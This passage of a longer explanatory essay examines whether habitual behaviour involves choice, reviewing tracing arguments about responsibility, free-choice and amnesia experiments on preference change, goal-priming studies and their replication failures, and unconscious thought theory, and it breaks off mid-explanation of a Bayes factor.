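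The letter also differs from the commuter's drive in how long the decision has to last. The plan to post a letter ends once the letter is in the box, and little is likely to change between Tuesday and Thursday. The commuter's habit has lasted for years. Suppose a tunnel has opened next to the bridge since she started her job, and she has never thought about it. She once chose the bridge over the town centre, but she has never chosen it over the tunnel. A higher toll would raise a similar doubt, since she decided that ten minutes were worth the old toll.

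### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

Philosophers use a related argument about responsibility, called tracing. The standard example is a driver who is too drunk to control his car when he hits someone. He can't avoid the crash by then, but people still hold him responsible because he freely chose to drink, knowing he would drive. The argument traces his responsibility for the crash back to that choice. In its usual form, it requires that the earlier choice was free and that the person could foresee, at least roughly, what it would lead to.

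The second condition is a problem for habits. The philosopher Manuel Vargas made this point in 2005 with the example of Jeff, a manager who is needlessly rude to the employees he lays off. Rudeness now comes naturally to Jeff, but as a teenager he set out to become obnoxious because he had noticed that obnoxious boys did better with girls. He could hardly have foreseen that this would affect how he dismissed people years later. Yet most people would blame Jeff for being rude, and tracing doesn't seem to explain why.

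A defender of tracing can answer that the teenage Jeff didn't need to foresee those particular employees, and that it may be enough that he could have foreseen treating some people badly. This answer works fairly well for Jeff, because hurting people is an obvious result of becoming obnoxious. It works less well when a harmless habit becomes harmful because the world has changed. If a school opens at the far end of the bridge, the commuter may be to blame for driving past it without paying attention, but mainly because she ought to pay attention now, rather than because of what she could foresee when she first compared the two roads.

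Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice also doesn't show that the later behaviour is itself a choice. The drunk driver is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink, but he didn't choose to crash. Similarly, even if the commuter is responsible for crossing the bridge because of an earlier choice, she may not be choosing to cross it now.

### Habits that began without a decision

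All of these arguments depend on an earlier decision or intention. *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes* objects that many habits have none, because a habit can form whenever a reward follows an action in a particular situation. The action may not have been intentional. The lecture notes mention utilisation behaviour, in which people with certain kinds of brain damage pick up and use whatever objects are in front of them. Or the action may have been intentional but the habit was not, as when someone eats chocolate after dinner, thinking of it as a rare treat, and ends up eating it every night.

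Schlosser's account covers the nightly chocolate. The person ate it on purpose each time, which is the right sort of history, so whether the habit is derivatively intentional depends on whether she would still endorse it. It is if she shrugs and says that she likes chocolate, but not if she wishes she could stop. However, she never chose to have chocolate every night, and saying that she likes it doesn't amount to a choice unless she has at least considered stopping.

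The commuter can't say whether her habit began with a decision. If she had followed a colleague's car over the bridge in her first week and kept taking that route, she would probably give the same answers about it. It would help to know whether a forgotten choice leaves some other trace, such as a stronger liking for what the person chose.

### The amnesia experiment

Psychologists have studied such traces mainly with the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. He asked women to rate eight household appliances. Each woman then chose which of two almost equally rated appliances to take home, and afterwards rated all eight again. The women now rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening of the gap between the two ratings the "spread".

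The best-known explanation for why people think less of options they have rejected is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Turning down something attractive is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that it was not so attractive after all. This seems to require memory, because someone who had forgotten the choice would have no reason to play down the rejected option.

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 patients with anterograde amnesia and 12 people of similar age without it. Patients with this condition lose new information as soon as something distracts them. The experiment had four steps:

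1. Each participant ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked.
2. The experimenter showed them two pairs of these prints and asked which pair they would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained the prints they had ranked 6th and 12th. Five similar choices involved new prints.
3. The participants spent some time naming foreign cities, and then ranked the prints again.
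4. They tried to pick out the four prints from the important choice and say which they had chosen.

The spread was 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 among the controls, which is not a reliable difference. Yet the patients could not remember which prints they had chosen. Of the prints they correctly picked out, they sorted 44 per cent correctly into chosen and rejected, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The controls sorted 91 per cent correctly. In a second experiment, with 32 students, half had to count tones while they chose and re-ranked. Their spread was 1.35 places, against 1.32 for the others.

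Lieberman and colleagues concluded that choosing changes people's preferences more or less automatically, and that the change can remain after they forget the choice. They allowed that the change might happen at the moment of choice, when even a patient with amnesia still has the options in mind. On this view, the commuter may like the bridge partly because she once picked it, even though she doesn't remember doing so.

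### A spread without any change of preference

In 2010, Chen and Risen raised a serious problem with this conclusion in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. The free-choice design can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings measure preferences imprecisely and a choice gives the experimenter more information about what the person already preferred.

For example, a woman gives both Lisbon and Oslo a 5 as holiday destinations. Lisbon is really worth 5.5 to her and Oslo 4.5, but her first ratings happened to miss the difference. Asked to choose, she picks Lisbon, because she does prefer it. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be close to their true values, so Lisbon gets 5.5 and Oslo 4.5. The experimenter calculates the spread by subtracting the change in the rejected option from the change in the chosen one:

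(5.5 − 5) − (4.5 − 5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

The spread is 1, although her liking for each city has not changed. The experimenter used her preferences to sort the cities into "chosen" and "rejected", and then found that she prefers the chosen one.

People don't always choose what they like better. If she picks Oslo by mistake, the same calculation gives a spread of −1. If she picks Lisbon with probability *p*, the average spread is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is 0.6 if she picks Lisbon 80 per cent of the time, and zero only if she is equally likely to pick either city. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, reports that the psychologists Sagarin and Skowronski defended the older research by arguing that the flaw matters less the more random people's choices are. This is true, but choices in these experiments are clearly not random. In Chen and Risen's first study,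 57 of 80 people chose the print they had ranked higher.

Chen and Risen also offered a proof of a general theorem that covers options with unequal ratings. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, showed that the theorem is wrong as stated, although a more limited version holds. The Lisbon and Oslo example doesn't depend on the general theorem, and experiments also show the flaw in the free-choice method.

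Chen and Risen demonstrated the flaw by changing the order of the tasks. Some participants ranked art prints, chose between the two they had ranked 7th and 9th, and then ranked the prints again. Others did both rankings before choosing. Their choice could not have affected rankings they had already finished, so any spread in this second group had to come from the flaw. With 80 people, the spread was 2.20 places when the choice came in the middle and 1.75 when it came last, which was not a reliable difference. With another 100 people, who expected to take home the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

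Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, point out that people who choose only after re-rating still show a spread, even though they have no choice to remember while they re-rate. A spread in patients with amnesia therefore doesn't show that a forgotten choice changed anything. In the amnesia experiment, Lieberman and colleagues also had participants rank a second set of prints twice without choosing between any of them, and found almost no spread. But this comparison doesn't solve the problem, because without a choice there was no extra information about which prints people really preferred.

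It is fairly safe to say that choosing something makes people like it a little more. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed past too quickly to read. They had actually seen strings of nonsense letters, so their choices could not reveal any preference, but they still came to like the destinations they believed they had picked. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half of the 0.61 in an earlier review. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 such studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40. These results leave open whether people have to remember choosing something for the choice to affect how much they like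 it.

### Remembered and forgotten choices

In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (2014), Salti, El Karoui and colleagues added a surprise memory test to the corrected design. Participants rated 120 holiday destinations, chose between pairs with similar ratings, rated everything again and then made further choices, which served as the control. At the end, they had to say which destinations they had chosen and which they had rejected. The researchers counted a choice as remembered only if the participant was right about both destinations in the pair.

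In the first experiment, with 24 people, the spread was larger than in the control for the choices they remembered, but not for those they had forgotten. Another 24 people saw a reminder, such as "you chose it", beside each destination during the second rating. Choosing added 0.64 points to their spread, compared with 0.25 points for those without reminders. A second experiment with 36 people again found an effect of choosing only for remembered choices.

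Memory might not produce the effect. Someone who has come to like Lisbon more may simply guess that she must have chosen it, in which case her changed preference explains her correct answer. Salti and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far people's ratings of single destinations had moved in either direction. Ratings had moved no further for remembered destinations than for forgotten ones, which counts against the guessing explanation. The researchers still warned that their results fell far short of direct evidence that memory causes the change.

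Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, from the same laboratory, drew a bolder conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017). They first replicated the result in 20 healthy adults while scanning their brains. During the second rating, the left hippocampus, a region involved in remembering events, was more active for destinations from earlier choices than for control destinations, but only when people remembered the choice. They then tested 12 patients with mild cognitive impairment that mainly affected their memory, and 12 people of similar age and education.

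Like Lieberman and colleagues, they found a large spread in the patients when the choice came between the two ratings, but it was no larger than when the patients chose after both ratings. For forgotten choices, the patients' results were about four times as likely if choosing had no effect as if it had one. The patients did show an effect for choices they remembered.

This is good evidence against the 2001 result, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The patients were right about both destinations in only 26.8 per cent of pairs. Guessing alone would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so many of the "remembered" choices were probably lucky guesses. Chammat and colleagues recognised this and repeated the analysis, counting a choice as remembered only if the patient was also sure of the answer. The pattern held, but it rests on 12 patients with mild memory problems.

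Other studies support this but don't settle it. Voigt (2022), in *Where do our preferences come from?*, reports that in her group's experiment, too, only remembered choices had a lasting effect on people's preferences. She thinks the preference begins to change during a hard decision, to break the tie, and that memory determines whether the change lasts. *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* found that people who misremembered their first choice between two paintings were much more likely to reverse it later. But a weak initial preference could explain both the poor memory and the reversal.

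Reale, Turriziani and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Preferences Through Memory*, found the usual pattern in 22 younger adults, but no effect of choosing in 11 older ones, even for choices they remembered. Eleven people are too few to show that the effect disappears with age, but the paper also describes two earlier studies in which older adults showed a weaker effect than younger ones, or none. The people in the amnesia experiment were in their early sixties on average, which is another reason to suspect that much of their spread came from the flaw.

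### From liking an option to choosing it

On present evidence, a completely forgotten choice probably has little or no effect on a person's later preferences. This doesn't show that the commuter's forgotten decision has stopped influencing her. The participants in these experiments chose once, between pictures they liked about equally, and rated them again within the same session. They had no particular reason to prefer one picture, so little of the choice remained once they forgot it. The commuter chose the bridge because it saved her ten minutes, and she can forget the morning she worked this out and still know that the bridge is quicker. She has also acted on the decision hundreds of times, and a rating scale is unlikely to detect whatever those repetitions have done to her behaviour.

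One study, by Tali Sharot and colleagues, covered a period more like hers. They measured preferences again more than two and a half years after the original choice and reported that the effect had lasted. But the control choices came at the end of that period, when the same people chose again after their second rating. Salti and colleagues, and Izuma and Murayama, object that choices made years apart may not be comparable.

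Even if better experiments eventually confirm Lieberman and colleagues' view that forgotten choices go on shaping what people like, this wouldn't show that people choose what they do as a result. Advertising and childhood meals also shape preferences, but liking a cereal because of an advertisement isn't enough to make eating it a choice. A person's own earlier choice is more plausibly part of her than an advertisement is. But if all that remains of that choice is a slight extra liking, it affects her in much the same way, and she still has to decide what to eat.

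It matters more whether the reason for the old decision still guides what she does. Suppose a colleague tells the commuter that the route through the town centre is now quicker. If she changes roads, then saving time was still guiding her, even though she had forgotten the decision. If she believes him and still wants to save time but keeps driving over the bridge, the decision explains how she formed the habit but no longer gives her a reason to keep it.

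## Experiments that try to set goals without awareness

The commuter set herself the goal of saving time, even if she has forgotten doing so. Some psychologists think a situation can also prompt someone to pursue a goal without noticing, even if she has not adopted it on that occasion. Most of the evidence comes from priming experiments, in which researchers expose people to a word, picture or other cue to influence what they do later without their noticing the influence. The early results were striking, but independent researchers have mostly failed to reproduce them.

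### How a situation could trigger a goal

John Bargh proposed the idea in 1990 and called it auto-motive theory. As Gollwitzer and Bargh explain, psychologists already knew that outside events can bring a stereotype to mind without the person intending it. Bargh suggested that the mind stores goals much as it stores stereotypes, so outside events should be able to activate goals too. For example, a student who tries to do well every time she enters an exam hall comes to associate the hall with doing well. Eventually the hall activates the goal by itself, and the goal then directs her behaviour as if she had set it deliberately.

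A goal can produce different responses in different circumstances, unlike a habit that a situation triggers directly. If the exam turned out to be oral, the goal of doing well would still help the student, but a habit of underlining key words would not.

Thinking of an outcome is not the same as wanting it, however. People read the word "win" all the time without trying harder at anything. Custers and Aarts (2010), in *The Unconscious Will*, proposed a mechanism to fill this gap:

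1. A cue activates the representation of an outcome, such as spending time with friends.
2. People have learned which actions lead to which outcomes, so thinking of the outcome prepares the actions.
3. If the person associates the outcome with positive feeling, the feeling acts as a reward signal, and she puts effort into reaching the outcome.

An experiment with a handgrip tested the second and third steps separately. The experimenters flashed words about physical exertion on a screen, too briefly for people to see them consciously. They also showed some people positive words, such as "good". Then everyone squeezed the grip when a signal appeared. People who had been shown the exertion words started squeezing earlier, but only those who had also been shown positive words squeezed harder and for longer. The exertion words did not change how motivated people said they were.

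In another experiment that Custers and Aarts describe, people could earn a pound or a penny by squeezing, and a picture of the coin appeared before each squeeze. They squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture was too brief to see. This is good evidence that an unseen cue can affect effort, but not that it can set a goal, because these people already knew they were squeezing for money.

Custers and Aarts's own study of teenagers and young adults comes closer. They flashed words about socialising at some participants before a test of skill with a computer mouse. Everyone then learned that, if there was time left after the test, they could enter a lottery for tickets to a student party. Those shown the socialising words worked faster, especially if they associated socialising with positive feeling. Habit doesn't explain this, because people don't habitually move a mouse quickly in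 order to meet friends. If the words did have this effect, they activated something that led participants to use a means they had only just heard about, as a goal should.

### The five experiments of 2001

The best-known experiments are older, and *The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001) reported five of them. In the first, 78 students looked for hidden words in a grid of letters. Some had a list that included words like "win", "compete" and "succeed", while the others had neutral words like "ranch", "carpet" and "river". They then did more word searches with only a theme to go on, such as food or colours. The students who had looked for achievement words found more words in these later searches. When questioned afterwards, they did not think the first puzzle had affected their performance on the later ones.

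The second experiment used a game in which players share a stock of fish and decide how many of their catch to put back. Players who take too much ruin the stock for everyone. Players put more fish back if they had worked with words about cooperation before the game.

A sceptic could accept both results and still deny that the words had activated a goal. Reading "compete" might make a puzzle look more like a contest. Or the idea of success might affect people's behaviour directly, much as seeing someone yawn makes people yawn. The remaining three experiments were meant to rule out such explanations.

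The third relied on timing. An idea brought to mind usually fades within minutes, but Bargh and colleagues argued that a goal gets stronger until the person attains it. Some participants therefore spent five minutes drawing their family tree between the first puzzle and the later task. For the later task, participants either did another set of word searches or formed an impression of a person, which should depend only on what ideas are in mind. The delay more than doubled the effect of the achievement words on the word searches, while their effect on impressions faded.

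The fourth experiment tested persistence. Participants made words out of letters, and a hidden camera recorded whether they stopped when a voice told them to. In the fifth, the experimenters interrupted a word task and later let participants choose between going back to it and doing something more entertaining. Participants who had first been exposed to achievement words were more likely to keep working after being told to stop, and more likely to go back to the interrupted task.

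These last two results, if they are real, are the hardest to explain without a goal. Having the idea of success in mind might make someone work faster, but it is less clear why it would bring her back to a dull task when a better one is available. Going back also looks like commitment rather than mere desire, and so more like an intention.

### Flexibility, interference and conflict

Bargh's theory predicts that an unconscious goal can adapt when circumstances change. Ran Hassin, Bargh and a colleague tested this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people use feedback to work out the rule for sorting cards. The rule changes without warning, for example from colour to shape, and to do well people have to stop following the old one. Custers and Aarts report that achievement words made people more flexible on this test.

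A conscious goal could account for all of this adapting, even though it seems to pass the value test of choice. Everyone who takes the card test consciously tries to sort the cards correctly and can see the feedback, so the words might just make them try a little harder.

Marien, Custers and colleagues (2012), in *Unconscious goal activation and the hijacking of the executive function*, tested whether an unconscious goal makes people worse at other tasks. Executive control is the limited capacity people use to hold back an automatic response or keep their attention on a task. If an unconscious goal uses some of that capacity, less should be left for anything else. In six experiments, the researchers subliminally activated a goal of socialising, an academic goal or one of the participant's own goals. People then did worse at tasks such as suppressing an automatic response or spotting errors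 in a text. Activating the goal consciously had a similar effect, and the interference was greater when the goal mattered to the person.

Participants who want to please the experimenter are unlikely to do worse on purpose, so this design has an advantage over the word searches. Distraction is a more serious rival explanation. A reminder of something people care about can take their mind off proofreading even if they are not pursuing it as a goal, and the more they care about it, the more the reminder probably distracts them.

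If people can pursue goals unconsciously, they may sometimes pursue two that conflict. Kleiman and Hassin tested this in *Non-conscious goal conflicts* (2011), which is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether people set priorities without knowing it. In six experiments, they looked for four signs of conflict in people who were not aware of any: slower decisions, more varied decisions, greater sensitivity to information in their surroundings, and higher skin conductance, which indicates arousal. They found these signs and concluded that goals can conflict outside awareness.

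Two goals can conflict without the person ranking them. Suppose the commuter wants both to save time and to avoid the toll, and she hesitates slightly at the junction without knowing why. Her hesitation suggests that both goals are affecting her, but they could slow her down just by preparing incompatible movements. To show unconscious prioritising, an experimenter would have to make one goal more valuable, find that people then favour it more often, and show that they are unaware of both goals. Custers and Aarts's theory predicts this result, since they hold that a more rewarding goal can displace a primed one, but the four signs of conflict don't test that prediction.

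In 2014, Julie Huang and Bargh went further with their selfish goal model. They based it on Richard Dawkins's idea of the selfish gene, which holds that natural selection acts on genes even though whole organisms live and die. Similarly, in their model, goals determine which behaviours occur even though the whole person carries them out. This would explain why someone may be inconsistent, serving one goal in the morning and an opposing one in the afternoon. It would also make it hard to say that the person chose anything. Newell and Shanks, who count only whole individuals as making decisions, would presumably reject this description. Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior?*, questions whether unconscious goals are this independent, and instead describes control as a hierarchy in which lower levels operate inside higher ones. If so, a goal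 the commuter is not thinking about, such as keeping to her lane, might operate only as part of her conscious goal of getting to work.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Researchers usually report the size of a priming effect as Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary:

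*d* = (average of primed group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If primed students find 21 words on average, control students find 19, and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A randomly picked primed student has a 50 per cent chance of beating a randomly picked control student when *d* is zero, about a 61 per cent chance when *d* is 0.40, and about a 69 per cent chance when it is 0.70.

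In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the first of the 2001 experiments with 98 students. They estimated that the original experiment had found an effect size of *d* = 0.70. Bargh no longer had the original puzzles, so they made new ones from the published description. To keep the experimenter from knowing who had which words, they had each student take a folded, taped puzzle from a box and solve it alone in a room.

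The students with achievement words found an average of 17.81 words and those with neutral words found 19.36, the opposite of the predicted effect. Harris and colleagues calculated a *d* of −0.24 in an analysis that also took gender into account; the two averages alone would give about −0.41. They then repeated the version with the five-minute delay, which should have produced a larger effect. In this experiment, which had 66 students, those with achievement words averaged 19.28 and those with neutral words averaged 19.29, and *d* was −0.03.

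The first replication had a 93 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.70, and the second had an 80 per cent chance. Neither had even a 20 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Harris and colleagues therefore had good evidence against the effect that Bargh's group reported, but not against a small one. The original experiment had fewer people, so it could not have detected a small effect reliably either.

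Harris and colleagues also suggested how the original result could have come about without priming. Bargh's group seem to have used just one puzzle for each set of words. If the achievement puzzle contained more diagonal words, and so did the later puzzles, solving it would have been better practice for them. Bargh, who reviewed their article, suggested that they had failed to replicate the result because their experimenter had waited outside the room. They replied that other researchers had reported priming effects in studies run over the internet, where no experimenter is present.

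Nobody seems to have tried to closely repeat the other three experiments, on cooperation, persistence and returning to an interrupted task. FORRT's entry on *The automated will*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists only the article by Harris and colleagues. Given what happened to the word searches, it would be unwise to rely on these results until someone has checked them independently.

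An experimenter's expectations can affect the results considerably. In a famous 1996 study, Bargh and two colleagues reported that people walked out of the laboratory more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, found no such effect in a larger sample when they timed people automatically. In a second experiment, they led half the experimenters to expect slow walking and the other half to expect fast walking. The primed participants walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. These studies concerned a stereotype rather than a goal, but laboratories used much the same methods for both.

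The widest check so far covers social priming in general, meaning any claim that subtle cues change people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 original findings. The replications involved 30,372 people, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. Eighteen replications had at least one of the original researchers on the team. Twelve of these succeeded, and the average *d* across the 18 was 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average *d* was 0.002.

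One defence is that priming depends on subtle features of the setting, which the original researchers know how to get right. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent attempts, and all 52 attempts would have had to miss the right conditions. The defence could still be true of a particular experiment, but it is a much less plausible explanation of the whole pattern than the alternative, which is that researchers who believe in an effect have more ways of finding it, often without meaning to. Preregistering a study, which means publishing the plan for it in advance, removes many of those ways, and only one of the 27 preregistered attempts succeeded.

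The review left out studies that compare each person's behaviour under different cues, because these rarely report the figures needed to calculate *d*. The coin experiment used this design, so the failures in the review don't count directly against it.

### The favourable meta-analyses

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one average, have found that priming has a clear effect. *On priming action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) summarises one that covers experiments with words connected to an action or goal. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, White and colleagues, 2022) also included cues that do not name any behaviour, such as words about God. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (Latham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covered only achievement goals and outcomes that matter to employers, such as job performance and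 creativity.

| Source | Results combined | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Weingarten and colleagues | 352 effects of action and goal words | about 0.35 |
| Dai and colleagues | 867 effects of all kinds of cue | 0.38 |
| Latham and colleagues | 43 effects of achievement cues | 0.44 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues | 18 replications with an original author | 0.40 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues | 52 independent replications | 0.002 |

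Averages like the first three can show an effect where none exists, because journals prefer positive results. Original social priming studies typically had 57 participants. With 57 people split into two groups, a difference usually has to reach a *d* of about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Even if priming did nothing, a few studies would pass this mark by luck, and if journals published mainly those, the average of the published results would be a respectable effect. In the original studies that Mac Giolla and colleagues examined, the average *d* was 0.72.

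Both of the larger meta-analyses tried to correct for this. Weingarten and colleagues estimated which results were missing, added them in and still found a *d* of about 0.31. They concluded that selective publication could not explain the whole effect, though they also found that the studies on average had too few participants to detect it. Dai and colleagues used newer corrections, and their average hardly changed. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that every correction depends on assumptions about how researchers and journals selected the results, which nobody knows. This objection is fair, and a large new experiment that will be published whatever it finds needs no such assumption.

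Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, examined an earlier version of the meta-analysis by Latham's group. They concentrated on experiments in real workplaces, where the reported effects were largest. In one of these, employees at a fund-raising call centre raised nearly 30 per cent more money when they had seen a photograph of a woman winning a race. Shanks and Vadillo assembled their own set of 13 effects, from 683 people, and found signs of publication bias and samples that were too small. They also noted that the earlier meta-analysis put the average *d* for goal priming in workplaces at 0.68, twice the 0.34 that a much larger review found for experiments in which people were openly given a goal. It would be very surprising if priming worked twice as well as openly giving people a goal.

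Latham and colleagues answered that their group had predicted smaller effects in workplaces than in laboratories, so they had no motive to pick studies that showed the opposite. They also asked a researcher with no stake in the matter to check their overall result, and she found negligible publication bias. This helps with the question of how they picked their studies, but it can't recover unpublished ones. Latham and colleagues found only one unpublished experiment that met their criteria. They also accept that, with so few workplace experiments, the possibility of publication bias among them is "self-evident".

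In the meta-analyses, the strength of priming depended on how much people valued the behaviour. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger priming when the behaviour was important to people, for example because it led to a reward. Priming also seemed weaker when people had had a chance to satisfy the goal, just as thoughts of food have less effect after a meal. Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value of a behaviour weakened priming, but only when the cue named a behaviour or a goal. Behaviour ought to depend on value if the words activate a goal, but it is not obvious why value or satisfaction should matter if the words just bring ideas to mind.

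But publication bias could also produce this pattern. Many of the studies were designed to show that priming works in one condition and not in another. If journals favoured the studies in which value made the predicted difference, a meta-analysis would show that difference even if it weren't real. A large, preregistered experiment by an independent team could settle this by varying how much people value the outcome. Until someone finds the effect that way, the pattern is a reason to test for unconscious goals but not much evidence that they exist.

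Bargh published a blog post in 2012 titled "Priming effects replicate just fine, thanks". He still holds that three decades of research suggest goals work in the same way whether or not people are conscious of them, with the same brain regions involved and the same effects on behaviour. But much of the evidence about unconscious goals comes from priming experiments. If those experiments did not activate any goals, they are not evidence that unconscious goals resemble conscious ones.

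Hassin has defended an even broader principle, that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious ones can, including the pursuit of goals. *Definitely maybe*, a critical review, challenged his reading of the evidence. A published reply accepted that some of the findings were open to question, including some of the repliers' own, but complained that the critics had ignored most of the research on the subject, such as the work on unconscious cognitive control. The complaint is reasonable, because the failure of one kind of experiment doesn't refute the rest. But that failure does mean that the case for unconscious goals now has to rest on evidence other than the best-known experiments.

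### Tasks that people had already accepted

Even if an independent team successfully repeated all five of the 2001 experiments, the results would show at most that words like "succeed" changed how hard students worked at word searches they had consciously agreed to do. Most students already want to do well, so the words may have strengthened an existing goal rather than created a new one.

The questions researchers ask about motivation do not rule this out. Custers and Aarts report that people who work harder usually say they were more motivated, but that priming does not affect what they say. They infer that the experience of pursuing a goal may be something people work out afterwards. Even if that is so, a student who says she wanted to do well can be right about her goal without knowing why she tried a bit harder than usual. She passes the intention test for solving the puzzle, and the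 priming words explain only her extra effort.

The fishing game is closer to a choice, because the players have to decide how many fish to put back, but they make this decision consciously. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* distinguishes between a conscious decision that a prime influences and a decision that is itself unconscious, and puts achievement priming in the first group. The players don't know that certain words have made cooperation count for more in their decision. Someone who buys more food than usual because she is hungry is likewise unaware of part of the weighing, but she still chooses what to buy.

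The persistence experiment comes closest to showing something stronger, because people carried on after being told to stop. They had agreed to do the task, but not to continue it after that. If the result held up, it might show that a goal can guide people against an instruction they have consciously accepted. Even then, they may not have chosen to carry on, just as the commuter doesn't choose the bridge when she goes there out of habit after deciding to switch routes.

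To show that people can adopt a goal unconsciously, an experimenter would need to get participants to pursue a goal that they had not already agreed to pursue and could reach in several ways. The participants would have to choose a suitable way, change it when it stopped working, and be unable to name the goal even when asked at the time. The party-ticket study has some of these features, but its participants were already taking the mouse test and knew about the lottery.

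## Experiments on whether people weigh options better without thinking

Someone looking for a flat knows that she is choosing and which flats she is choosing between. But she may not know how much the rent is counting against the location, and she might even weigh them while her mind is on something else. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis thinks this works better than deliberating for complicated decisions. The participants in his experiments know what they want, whereas the priming experiments tried to give people a goal without their noticing. He tests whether participants can compare the options without consciously thinking about them.

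### Unconscious thought theory

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren set out "unconscious thought theory" in 2006. They argued that conscious thought can handle only a little information at a time, so it works poorly for choosing between options with many features. Unconscious thought, they said, has a much larger capacity and can weigh each feature properly. On their theory, someone facing a complicated choice should take in the facts, do something else for a while, such as a crossword, and then choose. They expected no advantage from this for simple choices.

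Dijksterhuis claims that people go on weighing a car's features while they do a crossword. This is a much stronger claim than that hunches are sometimes good, because a good hunch may involve very little weighing, as when an experienced buyer recognises a bad car at a glance.

In the standard experiment, people read 48 short statements, one at a time, about four cars with invented names. Each statement describes one of a car's 12 features as good or bad, for example "Nabusi has good mileage". One group then thinks about the cars for three minutes, while another does a word puzzle, and everyone picks a car. In 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that 60 per cent of the puzzle group picked the best car, compared with 25 per cent of the group that thought about the cars. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference was seven people.

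Even if distracted people reliably chose better than people who deliberated, this would not show that distraction helps, because deliberating might have made choices worse. Newell and Shanks therefore require distracted people to do better than people who choose immediately too, and few experiments have met both conditions. In a 2008 study by Payne and colleagues, people who could deliberate for as long as they liked chose just as well as distracted people. Only those who had to keep thinking for a fixed time did worse.

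### How experimenters define the best option

Experimenters usually count the good features and call the car with the most of them the best. In a typical set, one car has nine good features out of 12, two have six and one has three. Counting is a special case of adding up weights:

score = (weight of feature 1 × value of feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 × value of feature 2) + …

The value is 1 if the feature is good and 0 if it is bad, and the experimenter sets every weight to 1. A buyer who drives long distances might use quite different weights:

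| Feature | Buyer's weight | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Handling | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Legroom | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup holders | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sunroof | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Number of good features** | | **3** | **2** |
| **Score with the buyer's weights** | | **4** | **9** |

Car A has the most good features, but car B is much better for this buyer. If she picks car B, the experimenter marks her wrong even though she weighed the features sensibly. This could happen in a real experiment, since the 2006 study counted cup holders as heavily as fuel economy. The problem is less serious when one car has far more good features than the others, because most people's weights would favour it too.

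In 2009, Newell and colleagues had people choose an option and then rate how important each feature was to them. Most had picked the option that their own ratings favoured, whether they had deliberated, done a puzzle or chosen at once. Dijksterhuis and colleagues objected that people can rate features to justify a choice they have already made. This worry is reasonable, since there is evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

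Usher and colleagues avoided the problem in 2011 by collecting the ratings first and then building a set of options for each person in which one was clearly the best. Almost 70 per cent of the distracted participants picked it, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of those who deliberated. This is probably the theory's best result, although the samples were small and there was no group that chose immediately.

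Srinivasan and Mukherjee worked out that a person could find the best option in the materials Usher's group used by considering only seven of the 12 features. Picking the best option therefore does not show that someone weighed all 12, so high scores are weak evidence that unconscious thought has an unusually large capacity.

### The replication with 399 students

By 2011, supporters of the theory had combined the existing studies and listed the conditions under which distraction seemed to help most. These included showing pictures of the options, grouping the information by option and using a word-search puzzle as the distraction. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested 399 psychology students under all of these conditions. Each student chose between cars and between apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after doing the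 puzzle.

The students picked the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 per cent of the time after the puzzle, which was not a statistically significant difference. To measure how strongly the results counted against an advantage, Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict them:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if distraction gives no advantage ÷ probability of the results if it gives the advantage its supporters expect

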